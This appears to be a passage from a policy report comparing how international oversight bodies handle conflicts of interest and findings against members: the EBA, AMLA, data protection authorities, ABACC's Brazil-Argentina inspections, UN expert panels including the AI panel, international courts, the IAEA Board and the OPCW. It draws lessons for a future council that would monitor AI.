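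Emily O'Reilly, who investigated complaints about EU institutions as European Ombudsman, was not persuaded. In her February 2022 *Decision on the European Banking Authority’s refusal to grant public access*, she wrote that it was difficult to see why one sort of conflict should exclude a member and the other should not. Members had a legal duty to act independently and in the interest of the EU as a whole, and she thought the accused supervisors should not have voted.

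By then the law had changed, and since January 2020 a member with a conflict of interest has had to stay out of both the discussion and the vote. The EBA's policy also covers a member who works for another authority in the same country as the accused authority, so the Maltese member would now have to step aside too. The EBA has extended these rules to its investigation panels.

This is a good recusal rule, and anyone drafting one for an AI body could copy most of it. But the European Court of Auditors judged that the main weaknesses in the EBA's governance remained after the 2020 reforms. National supervisors still dominated the board. Under the new rule, the eleven others who rejected the Danske finding could still have voted, and they would have had the same reasons to reject it.

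O'Reilly and the EBA also disagreed about secrecy. The EBA thought publishing votes would expose members to pressure from home. O'Reilly thought secrecy made pressure from accused colleagues on the same board more likely, because the public could not see who had given in. Both worries are reasonable. Keeping votes from the public may protect a member from her country's banks, but her colleagues heard the debate and can probably guess where she stood. The EBA released the records in October 2021, two and a half years after the vote.

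### A separate board for findings

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024) created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) with two boards, to separate rule-making from decisions about individual cases. The heads of national agencies sit on the General Board and vote on technical standards and guidelines. The Executive Board, which has a chair and five other full-time members, makes decisions about individual firms and individual national authorities.

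A national head can still influence a decision about a firm that AMLA supervises directly. The General Board may give an opinion on the draft, and the Executive Board must explain in writing if it departs from that opinion. The member from the firm's home country may join the discussion but must leave before the vote. The agency heads have no such right to give an opinion on decisions about national authorities under the rules on the two boards, so a finding like the one against Denmark and Estonia would not go before them.

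The difference comes from the members' jobs, not from the ban on instructions, which applies to both of AMLA's boards in almost the same words and applied to the EBA's board in 2019. Someone who works full time for AMLA has no national agency to defend, so nobody can threaten her with a finding against it, and *p* in the calculation above is zero. This also distinguishes her from an expert who serves in a personal capacity while keeping a post at a national institute.

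National officials regain influence at reappointment, though. The Commission draws up a shortlist for the five ordinary seats, the General Board proposes names from it, the European Parliament approves them, and the Council, where member governments sit, appoints them for four years. Towards the end of the term, the General Board, or a smaller committee drawn mostly from it, assesses each member, and the General Board may propose one extension. An executive who wants a second term therefore needs the support of people whose agencies she may have criticised. The chair is less exposed because the Commission proposes her extension, although the General Board also helps assess her. A single, longer term without renewal would have removed this problem for all six members.

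Members' careers after AMLA raise a similar but smaller concern. For 18 months, former members may not work for a firm that AMLA supervised directly, or for any other entity where the job could conflict with AMLA's legitimate interests. The European Union regulation does not mention national supervisors by name in this ban, although they are an obvious next employer for someone AMLA chose for her experience in fighting money laundering.

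The new procedure may also be too narrow to cover another case like Danske, which involved one bank. Under the text in Better Regulation's *Article 34 Action in cases of systematic failures of supervision* (2024), AMLA can investigate a financial supervisor over systematic failures that "affect multiple obliged entities", meaning several of the firms the rules cover. If a single bank is badly supervised, AMLA can instead ask the national supervisor to act and, if that fails, ask the Commission to put the bank under AMLA's supervision for up to three years. That might protect the public better than a finding against the supervisor would, but it would not settle whether the supervisor had broken the law.

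AMLA's Executive Board members took office in 2025, and the General Board's opinions on individual firms begin only in 2028, according to AMLA. Nobody yet knows how the Executive Board will behave when a powerful national supervisor is at fault. The Commission nevertheless proposed a similar design in December 2025 for the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EBA's sister agency for financial markets.

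### Why data protection authorities overrule each other

The European Data Protection Board is much like the EBA's board. Its voting members are the heads of the national authorities that enforce the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. An international company deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main EU office, which for many American technology companies is Ireland. The Irish authority investigates and circulates a draft decision, and the other authorities concerned can object. If the Irish authority rejects their objections, the dispute goes to the Board, whose decision is binding.

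In December 2020 the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to explain properly how it used people's data. In 2021 the Board told the authority to reassess the fine, and the authority set it at €225 million. In July 2022 the Irish authority proposed to stop Meta's transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States, but without a fine. The Board insisted on one in 2023, and Meta had to pay €1.2 billion.

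The rules explain part of the difference. At the EBA, a board that did not want to condemn anyone could end the case by rejecting the draft. The Data Protection Board has to settle the dispute, so its members can't end a case by abstaining. It first needs a two-thirds majority, but if it can't reach one within the time limit, a simple majority is enough, and the chair breaks a tie. Recusal doesn't explain the difference, because the regulation doesn't require the Irish authority to leave the vote.

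The incentives differ even more. The Board corrects a draft decision about a company, which is less humiliating for the Irish authority than a finding that it broke the law, and gives it less reason to retaliate. Few other authorities are responsible for companies of that size, so they are less likely to be in the same position. The decision also affects people in their own countries, whose complaints they have to answer. In the calculation, *C* and *p* are lower and *V* is higher, as in the last row of the table. The Danske scandal also crossed borders, but by 2019 the Estonian branch's misconduct was years old, and a finding would have done little for a supervisor in Lisbon or Warsaw.

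The fourth conflict remains, because the Board works mainly from the file the lead authority compiles and can't send its own investigators into a company. If the Irish authority had investigated the wrong things, the other national authorities might have had little to object to.

A council of AI safety institutes could work either way, depending on the question put to it. If another government complains that an institute wrongly cleared a model, the council could ask whether the institute failed in its duty. Its members would then be judging a peer, like the members of the EBA's board. Or the council could ask whether companies may release the model, and on what conditions, in all the countries that will use it. Directors from those countries would then have their own public to consider, and could overrule the home institute without finding it at fault.

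Directors of national AI institutes may find it easier to vote honestly than privacy regulators do. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so most directors would have little fear of a finding against their own institutes. But the United States or China could retaliate against a smaller country for its vote by cutting off its access to models or chips, whereas Ireland could do little to France or Germany for outvoting it on privacy. They also would not have to wait for the smaller country's institute to come before the council.

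## How Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Since 1991 Brazil and Argentina have checked each other's nuclear plants through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The two countries are its only members, and their officials run it at every level. ABACC has carried out more than 3,000 inspections, although the European Banking Authority's experience might lead one to expect it to fail, because each country judges the only partner that can judge it in return. Its best-known access dispute, over Brazil's Resende enrichment plant, was between Brazil and the IAEA, not between Brazil and Argentina.

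### A commission of national officials

ABACC's governing council is a Commission with two members from each country. The founding agreement does not say what posts they must hold. In *Afternoon Session*, a 1996 talk in Israel, Marzo, then a Brazilian officer of ABACC, said each country had so far sent the head of its nuclear commission or regulator and a representative of its foreign ministry. The members ABACC listed in late 2025 still fit this pattern, with two foreign ministry officials, one member from Argentina's Nuclear Regulatory Authority and one from Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission.

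Neither country can outvote the other on a council like this, so under any majority rule a finding against Brazil would need at least one Brazilian's support. But the Commission must also tell both governments about any anomaly, so a Brazilian who blocked a finding could not properly keep the facts from Argentina.

The secretariat is also evenly split, with six Argentines and six Brazilians, and its two most senior members swap the posts of Secretary and Deputy Secretary every year. When asked at the 1996 talk whether the governments pressed ABACC to reach particular conclusions, Marzo said he had never felt any pressure. He added that ABACC's officers earned about twice as much as people in similar posts at home, partly to protect their independence. Marzo is not a neutral witness, since he has spent much of his career at ABACC and was its Secretary in 2024.

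### Argentines in Brazil, Brazilians in Argentina

Argentine and Brazilian inspectors visit sites in each other's countries. None of them works for ABACC full time. Each government suggests names, the Commission approves a list, and the secretariat calls inspectors from it for particular missions. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), they are employees of the two countries' nuclear industries. Their own countries pay their salaries, while ABACC covers travel and a daily allowance, which Marzo called "very good".

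Cross-inspection sends these inspectors to the neighbour's plants, where loyalty to their own country gives them a reason to look hard. Staffing the body this way would be a bad idea if they inspected their own industry. Marzo said that inspectors were proud to represent their country and knew how bad it would be for them if the other side diverted material for a weapon. He tried to pair a safeguards specialist, who would check the books and measurements, with somebody who ran or designed the same type of plant and might notice an undeclared change. Laboratories in each country likewise analysed the other country's samples.

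ABACC also applied the rule to its own officers. When Marzo's Argentine counterpart planned an unannounced inspection of a Brazilian enrichment plant on a naval base, he told Marzo only that it would happen within about four weeks, and Marzo learned nothing more until the inspection was over. The operator could delay the inspectors at the gate for no more than two hours.

ABACC carried out 11 inspections and design checks in 1992, its first year of inspections, and 173 in 2024.

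| ABACC's work in 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| of which unannounced | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a plant's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days on site | 156 | 387 |

Brazil received about two and a half times as much inspection effort, although Argentina had twice as many facilities. Much of the gap probably comes from the transfer of spent fuel at Brazil's Angra 2 power plant, which kept inspectors there almost continuously from April to September. Still, the two countries evidently do not match each other's inspections one for one. Marzo said ABACC decided how often to inspect by published criteria, such as the amount and type of material at a plant. In 2025 ABACC made 119 inspections and had 98 inspectors on its list.

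Marzo also described a case in which an operator refused to give inspectors some information. The inspectors reported that they could not reach a conclusion about the plant. ABACC's Secretary faxed the four commissioners, and the commissioner from the foreign ministry of the operator's country told his minister, who told the president. The president ordered the people responsible to cooperate, and ABACC received the information within a week. Marzo contrasted this with the IAEA, which might wait three months for the next Board meeting.

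National officials helped here because a commissioner could reach his president quickly. But this works only if the president wants the problem solved. If the president had ordered the refusal, the same officials would have defended it.

### The IAEA checks both countries

A second agreement provides a check in case ABACC makes a mistake. Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement in December 1991, and it came into force in March 1994. Its text (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991) requires the IAEA to verify the findings of the two countries' common accounting system. The IAEA must make "independent measurements and observations", so it cannot rely on ABACC's findings alone.

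Under the agreement, both bodies must also avoid unnecessary duplication. Marzo admitted that the two requirements conflict, because an independent check has to repeat at least some of the work. In the early years the IAEA favoured independence. Its inspectors brought their own measuring instruments from Vienna and preferred not to use ABACC's unless their own broke. Five or six people from the two organisations sometimes crowded into a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of material.

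ABACC and the IAEA share much more now. ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras at plants in Brazil and Argentina, and inspectors from both bodies take samples together from the same randomly chosen items. This saves money, but an error or a trick that fooled one set of inspectors would be more likely to fool the other. The IAEA can still reach a different conclusion from ABACC's using the same evidence.

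The IAEA's Board can also report a matter to the UN Security Council without proof of cheating, if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that nobody has diverted material. Brazil, Argentina and ABACC can take other disputes about the agreement to arbitration, but they can't use arbitration to overturn that finding. So if the two governments agreed to keep inspectors out of a plant, the Board could treat their refusal as grounds for a report.

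### Resende and the Additional Protocol

Brazil tested these arrangements in 2004, shortly before it opened a uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The plant would make reactor fuel, but *Brazil’s Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science*, warned that it could make enough uranium for several nuclear weapons a year if Brazil configured it differently. IAEA inspectors visiting in April could not see many of the centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. Brazil said it had to protect its technology from competitors, while the IAEA wanted a better view to be sure nobody was diverting material.

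ABACC had already agreed to Brazil's terms. EBC's *Foreign Ministry releases note* (2004) reported that Brazil's foreign ministry emphasized this in a statement that month, while the IAEA was still negotiating. Inspectors returned on 19 October and reportedly saw the centrifuges' pipes and valves but not other components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Brazil and the IAEA reached a deal by the end of November.

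ABACC's early agreement looks bad, but its staff may have thought that measuring the uranium was enough, without anyone seeing the machines. Brazil may also have been hiding something other than a weapons plan. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* mentions persistent rumours that Brazil had copied a foreign centrifuge design and did not want inspectors to recognise it. The episode does establish that the outside inspectors asked for more than the joint body had, and saw more in October than in April.

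The Additional Protocol is an extra agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access, so that it can look for nuclear work that a state has not declared. Neither Brazil nor Argentina had one in 2004, though the Brazilian ambassador in Washington said his government was carefully vetting it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections*. In 2026 the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor was still urging Argentina to conclude one. Marzo had predicted some of this resistance in 1996, when he said both countries would refuse to let the IAEA visit a factory that made centrifuges but never handled nuclear material.

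ABACC could instead ask for access informally. It asked to see a large, unfinished Argentine reprocessing plant that held no nuclear material, and Argentina agreed, though it had no obligation to. Marzo said he could not point to a provision that gave ABACC the right to investigate a suspicious press report, but he was sure he would get access if he had a good reason. He also thought it would be hard to keep a project secret, because the nuclear community in the two countries was small and nearly everyone in it worked with ABACC as an adviser or inspector.

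Mutual inspection might expose a project that one country hides from the other. It offers outsiders little assurance if the two governments work together on such a project, because they would need the help of the people best placed to notice it.

The Quadripartite Agreement also lets either country exempt nuclear material from the usual checks to power a submarine. The country must first make an arrangement with the IAEA, but the arrangement cannot require it to reveal classified information. Marzo lectured on safeguards and the nuclear-powered submarine at a Brazilian institute in 2024, so the exemption is a practical question for ABACC. Outside checks would be harder on a submarine reactor than they were at Resende, because the secrets would be military as well as commercial.

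### Why it has worked so far

Rivalry is part of the explanation. With only two members, Brazil could easily retaliate for a finding by making the next inspection of Argentine plants more difficult. But an undetected Brazilian bomb would be a disaster for Argentina, so an accurate finding matters far more to an Argentine commissioner than the Danske finding did to a bank supervisor in Lisbon.

Having only two members also makes it clear who is responsible for inspecting each country's plants. A supervisor at the European Banking Authority could abstain and leave a case to the others, but if Argentina chooses not to scrutinize a Brazilian plant, there is no third member to do it.

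The low stakes may matter more than either. The 1991 agreement that created ABACC bans both countries from making, testing or possessing nuclear weapons. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, according to LAS-ANS (2019). As far as anyone knows, ABACC has never had to catch a government determined to cheat. Its secretariat found no evidence of non-compliance in 2024, but a weak monitor would also find none if both countries were complying. ABACC's record is therefore good evidence that cross-inspection can run smoothly for decades, but much weaker evidence that it would expose a weapons programme.

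Marzo said in 1996 that he did not know what would happen if relations between the two governments went bad. Argentina's ambassador to Brazil returned home in August 2026 amid tension with President Lula, according to a headline in NoticiasNet's *El Gobierno busca renovar su acuerdo nuclear con Estados Unidos* (2026). That October ABACC trained ten new Argentine inspectors in Buenos Aires, and in November officials from both foreign ministries met the IAEA at ABACC's headquarters in Rio. CARI, an Argentine foreign policy institute, argues that ABACC has shown that technical cooperation can outlast election cycles. But the 2026 dispute was a mild test, far less serious than a crisis in which one country suspects the other of building a bomb.

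### Could the two partners collude?

Two countries that inspect each other can agree to overlook violations, so cross-inspection protects Brazil and Argentina from each other but does not protect other countries, such as Chile, if the two collude.

An agreement to build weapons together seems unlikely, because each country would be helping to arm its neighbour. The IAEA would also take its own measurements at declared plants. These deterrents are weaker against a milder, more plausible kind of collusion, in which both governments simply prefer less outside scrutiny. Both have enrichment technology to protect, and an Argentine official who insisted on seeing Brazil's centrifuges could expect Brazil to ask for the same at Argentina's plant. Only the IAEA had no such incentive to avoid scrutiny, though no public evidence shows that the incentive influenced ABACC's decision on Resende.

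### What another pair of countries could copy

ABACC offers its experience as an inspiration to other regions. In December 2004, a few weeks after the Resende deal, Marzo (2004) presented the model in *Regional Arrangements* at a Dubai workshop on ridding the Gulf of weapons of mass destruction. ABACC attributes its credibility to continuous political commitment, technical and economic support from both countries, and its own independence in inspections. The two governments must supply all of these and could withdraw any of them.

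Brazil and Argentina's history before 1991 would be harder to copy than their rules. The countries signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and their experts began visiting each other's enrichment plants in 1987. In 1990 specialists from both sides met five or six times to write a single set of accounting rules. The two nuclear commissions at first planned to inspect each other without a joint agency, and mutual inspections began before the treaty that created ABACC was signed.

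Two powers still competing over the technology would start without that trust and with much more to hide. They could copy the exchange of inspectors, the paired experts and the surprise visits fairly easily, and rivalry would give their inspectors a strong reason to be thorough. Persuading them to accept an outside inspectorate would be harder. MIRI's two-member council of the United States and China, for instance, has no equivalent of the IAEA above it, so other countries would have to trust the two powers not to collude.

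## Members who serve as individuals and not for a government

The main alternative to a council of officials is a council of experts who serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from a government. Drug control and human rights treaties both use such councils, and the UN now has an AI panel of the same kind. In principle, this solves the problem that the European Banking Authority's board had, because no member speaks for the agency under examination. But governments usually nominate the experts and vote on their appointment, and many keep their jobs at home.

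### The drug control board

The International Narcotics Control Board is the closest example of a monitoring body whose members serve as individuals. It checks whether states comply with the UN drug treaties, starting with the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. Article 9 of the convention, as amended in 1972, gives the Board 13 members. The UN's Economic and Social Council, whose members are governments, elects three from a list drawn up by the World Health Organization and ten from government nominees.

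Article 9 also bars members from holding any position, or doing anything else, liable to impair their impartiality. The institute director who votes on her own clearance could keep her job under a ban on taking instructions if she promised to ignore her government, but a rule like Article 9 would probably require her to leave the institute before taking her seat. Governments also can't easily remove a member they dislike. The Economic and Social Council can dismiss a member who no longer meets the conditions, but only if nine of the 13 members recommend it.

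If the Board believes that a country is seriously endangering the aims of the convention, Article 14 lets it ask for an explanation and then call for remedies. If the government does nothing, the Board can notify the other parties and recommend that they stop trading controlled drugs with that country. These decisions also take nine votes, so any five members can block one. The accused country may send a representative to the meeting who cannot vote, whereas Denmark and Estonia had both a hearing and a vote in the Danske case.

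The Board is weaker on evidence because it works mainly from estimates and statistics that governments send in, and its members can visit a country only if the government agrees. Members serve for five years and can stand for re-election, so a member who wants a second term needs the votes of governments that the Board monitors.

### The human rights committees

The UN human rights treaties have committees of experts, known as treaty bodies, that examine how each state keeps its promises. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has 18 members. States nominate their own nationals and elect members to four-year terms, with re-election allowed.

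The Covenant requires members to serve in their personal capacity and to declare that they will be impartial, but unlike the Narcotics Board's rules, it does not bar them from holding conflicting jobs. Serving diplomats and civil servants have therefore sat on treaty bodies. *Electing the Experts* (Carraro 2019) treats expertise and independence as separate qualities. A government can easily nominate someone who has expertise but not independence, such as a foreign ministry lawyer who knows the Covenant well.

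In 2012 the chairs of the treaty bodies met in Addis Ababa and endorsed guidelines on independence. Under these Addis Ababa guidelines, members must be impartial, and a reasonable observer must be able to see that they are. The guidelines list nationality, place of residence, and present and past employment among the possible sources of conflict. A member stays out of the examination of her own country's report. This recusal rule is sound, but the guidelines govern how members behave after their election, so they can't stop a government from nominating one of its officials, or other governments from voting for him in exchange for a favour.

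### The UN's AI panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025. Its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in their personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't join. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so if appointed.

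More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied through an open call, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General Guterres then recommended 40 names, giving "due consideration" to nominations from governments, as the resolution required.

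The Assembly appointed all 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and 2 countries abstaining. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported.

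Ukraine abstained over the expert Russia had nominated, who its delegate said kept close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank who also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could not oppose him without withholding its support from the other 39. A single vote on the list protects members from a campaign against one of them, but it is a poor way to screen individuals.

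Another member, Yutaka Matsuo, also has an official role, as chair of an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Neither he nor Neznamov is breaking the panel's rules, which require members to disclose such posts but don't forbid them.

The limit of two members per nationality has worked as intended, and the 40 members come from 37 countries. But a member's nationality is a poor guide to who employs them. Only two members are American, while at least eleven work for American companies or universities, including one each at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Membership is unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so most members depend on an outside employer throughout their term.

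The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. It split into seven working groups, and any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. In June, Ressa told the General Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, but that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She said readers should therefore take the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

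That preliminary report came out on 1 July, and the first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel has also begun publishing short briefs on single topics. In the second, published on 22 November, it advised countries that they can benefit from AI by adapting open models or building narrower systems, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported.

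The panel's job is to summarise existing research. The resolution gives it no inspection powers, such as the right to enter a laboratory, test a model or demand documents. The panel does not cover military AI, and its reports may not prescribe policy. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, and he repeated his call for independent oversight as a separate step, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

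The panel's first year therefore offers some evidence that experts from rival countries can agree on the science of AI, but no member has yet had to decide whether her own country or employer broke a rule.

### How judges vote on their own countries

International judges have had to make that kind of decision many times. They promise to be impartial, and researchers can count their votes.

Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, compared how judges at the UN's main court, which settles disputes between states, voted when their own country was a party and when it was not. Judges sided with their own country about 90 per cent of the time. They also favoured countries about as rich as their own, and there was weaker evidence that they favoured countries with a similar political system or culture.

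Some of the 90 per cent may reflect selection rather than loyalty. A country with no judge on the court may appoint one for its case, and will naturally pick a lawyer who shares its view of the law. Such a judge could in good conscience vote for the country that chose her. Still, if each side has a judge and both judges vote for their own side on the same question, at least one of them is wrong. The other party also has little reason to care whether loyalty or selection explains the vote.

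Evidence from the European Court of Human Rights is more encouraging. Voeten (2008), in *The Impartiality of International Judges*, analysed dissents there and found no evidence that judges systematically followed cultural or geopolitical loyalties, but some evidence that those with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments. The judges differed most clearly in their legal views, with some deferring to governments much more than others. Judges from former socialist countries were more likely to find violations by their own and other former socialist governments.

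The International Court of Justice decides disputes between governments, while most complaints at the European Court of Human Rights come from individuals. A European judge who rules against her own government is therefore usually not ruling in favor of a rival state. The judge from the accused country always sits, because she knows its law, but in an ordinary chamber she has only one of seven votes. If one government accused another of clearing a dangerous AI model, the case would be more like those at the International Court of Justice, and I expect national loyalty would matter more.

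### What experts lose without a state behind them

An expert who serves as an individual has no government to turn to for help. ABACC's commissioners could bring an operator's refusal to a president's attention, but a professor on a panel of individuals has no such route. She may also have to rely on evidence from the companies she is assessing. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University (2026) made this complaint about the UN panel's first report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They pointed out that the panel warns about developers testing their own systems, yet bases its claims about AI capabilities largely on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

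It is also harder for a body whose members serve as individuals to gain political influence. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that all bodies of this kind face a dilemma. Too much government involvement damages their scientific credibility, but governments may ignore a body that is completely cut off from them. Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have a loose guiding role and more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

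Governments approve the summary of each report by the UN's climate panel line by line. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggested a milder control for the AI panel, in which an Advisory Council could amend a report by a two-thirds majority. The UN rejected this kind of control, and nobody outside the AI panel has to approve its findings. The United States still voted against the panel. A monitoring body with the same design might produce honest findings about American models but have no means of getting the US government to act on them.

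Governments also keep a good deal of influence over bodies whose members take no instructions, mostly through appointments.

| Body | Who proposes members | Who appoints them | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Narcotics Control Board | Governments and the World Health Organization | Economic and Social Council | 5 years, renewable |
| Human Rights Committee | Governments | States in the Covenant | 4 years, renewable |
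| European Court of Human Rights | Each government lists three candidates | Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe | 9 years, not renewable |
| UN AI panel | Secretary-General, after an open call | General Assembly | 3 years, with no rule on renewal in the resolution |

The General Assembly also has some control over the AI panel because it may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review in 2027, more than a year before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

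### Longer terms, screening and disclosure

Judges on the European Court of Human Rights, unlike AMLA's executives, serve a single nine-year term, which replaced renewable six-year terms in 2010. The change fits Voeten's evidence about insecure careers. But judges still need work after their terms end, and a government can offer or withhold it. A single term would do even less to protect the independence of the AI panel's members, who keep their jobs while they serve.

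Screening can keep out weak or compromised candidates before anyone votes. Since 2010 a panel of experts has advised European governments on their candidates for the human rights court, although they can ignore the advice. The UN also screened applicants for the AI panel, but the American complaint shows that governments that distrust the screeners will distrust the people they choose.

Disclosure is the simplest remedy, but it works only if somebody acts on what members disclose. When the AI panel's first report came out, Tucker and colleagues found no declarations of individual members' interests. They compared this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and with the climate panel, which keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. They stressed that they had found no evidence of capture. They want published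 declarations, a conflicts committee and recusal rules, so that a member who works for Meta, for instance, would know when to withdraw from a discussion.

An AI monitoring body could combine the Narcotics Board's ban on conflicting jobs with the European court's single term. It would then have to pay its members properly, since few leading researchers would give up a career for an unpaid seat. It would also have to keep the term fairly short, because after nine years away from the laboratories an expert might no longer understand the models she was judging.

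## How councils of states vote on findings at the IAEA and the OPCW

Governments that don't trust experts to judge them usually judge one another through a council of delegates, such as the IAEA's Board of Governors or the OPCW's Executive Council. Each delegate votes on behalf of a state, so nobody expects impartiality, and the outcome depends heavily on which states have seats and how many votes a decision needs.

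### Seats for the most advanced

Every year the IAEA's outgoing Board designates 13 of the next Board's 35 members. Ten seats are for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the other three go to the leading state in each region not represented among those ten. The General Conference, where every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 members for two-year terms.

The leading nuclear states sit on every outgoing Board, so in effect they renew their own seats. The United States spoke of "11 de facto permanent members" as early as 1969, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history of the Board drawn from the agency's archives.

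The arrangement dates from the negotiations of 1955 and 1956. In its first draft, the United States proposed a Board of 16 seats, ten of them for the countries that would contribute most of the nuclear material and technical help. Belgium, then a major producer of raw nuclear material, argued that the agency could not exist without the producers. India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries were likely to dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation" for the atomic age. Twelve countries eventually agreed on 23 seats. Ten went to advanced states, three went to producers and a supplier of technical assistance, and the other ten were to be filled by election.

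Countries without a designated seat had to rely on elections, which did not always go as they expected. Some negotiators believed they had informally agreed that Africa and the Middle East, then a single region, would get two elected seats. At the first election, in 1957, the region's second candidate lost. In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment to give the region more seats, but at the same session it again failed to elect an African country. The Board later invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership".

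### Why the Board stopped growing

The Board grew to 25 members in 1963 and 34 in 1973. It gained a 35th in 1984, when China joined the agency and the Board agreed, unanimously and without discussion, to recommend another designated seat. By then, members had been arguing for seven years about whether to add a few elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. Mayhew finds that developing countries usually pressed for enlargement, while richer ones resisted or delayed it. The United States argued in the 1980s that a Board of 44 would reach consensus less easily and cost more to run.

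In 1999 the General Conference approved an increase to 43 seats, but the amendment takes effect only when two-thirds of the member states accept it. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 had accepted. Acceptances had risen by eight since 2017, or one a year. The amendment will never take effect at that rate if the number required keeps growing as it did from 2007 to 2025, when it rose from 96 to 120 because new countries joined the agency.

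Even with enough acceptances, the Board and the General Conference would each have to approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list that puts every member state in a region. Arab states have objected to having Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group, and some diplomats told Mayhew that even the existence of a draft list would be too sensitive to discuss. Twelve member states still belong to no regional group, so they can't stand for election. Kazakhstan spent more than thirty years trying to join one before the Far East group admitted it.

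In 1957, 23 of the IAEA's 60 members sat on its Board, or 38 per cent. Now 35 of about 180 do, or 19 per cent. More states are therefore subject to findings on which they have no vote, though this doesn't necessarily make the findings less accurate.

An AI monitoring body might have to offer the leading AI states a similar bargain, because without them it would have little to monitor. If so, its founders should not expect to correct the allocation of seats later. The IAEA's annual designation allows members to be replaced, but when China joined, the Board added a seat instead of taking one from an existing member. An outdated allocation could be a bigger problem for an AI body, because the ranking of AI powers could change much faster than the ranking of nuclear powers has.

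### How Russia lost one seat and kept another

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of all member states elects all 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council for two-year terms, with a fixed number from each region. Each region is supposed to give some of its seats to the countries with the largest chemical industries, but no country is guaranteed a seat.

In November 2023, Russia stood for another term on the OPCW's council and lost to Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania, which took the available Eastern European seats. It ran again in 2024 and lost. Russia is still a member of the OPCW and votes in the full conference, but it has no vote in the council, which handles most compliance questions between the conference's sessions.

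Russia has kept its seat on the IAEA Board throughout its war in Ukraine, although its forces occupy a Ukrainian nuclear power station. When the Board designated the states most advanced in nuclear technology for seats in 2026–27, the EU (2026) called it "unacceptable" that a designated member continued to violate another member's territory. But the EU acknowledged that the decision was based on the Statute and only took note of it.

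Elections let members remove a rule-breaking state from the council, but members can also use them to punish a state that is merely unpopular. A great power that loses its seat has less reason to cooperate, and the United States and China would both consider this if asked to join an AI body with a fully elected council.

### What the secretariat left to the Board on Iran

At both organisations, the secretariat has traditionally established the facts and the states have drawn the political conclusion. In its resolution on Iran of 12 June 2025, for example, the IAEA's Board begins by commending the "professional, independent and impartial efforts" of the director general and his staff (IAEA 2025, text on the Iran Watch website). It then draws its own conclusion that Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" constitute non-compliance (quoted in the Kyabram Free Press, an Australian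 newspaper).

This division protects the staff, because inspectors who had to declare a state in breach would face much more pressure over how they described a uranium particle. It also lets governments control the timing of findings. In June 2024 the Board censured Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at Turquzabad and Varamin, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024), but it did not then find Iran in non-compliance. Five months later it asked the secretariat to write a comprehensive assessment, and it based its June 2025 finding of non-compliance on that assessment.

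Voting has been fairly stable since then. In November 2025, the Board passed a resolution demanding that Iran comply "fully and without qualification" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). In June 2026, it passed another ordering Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium (Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, 2026).

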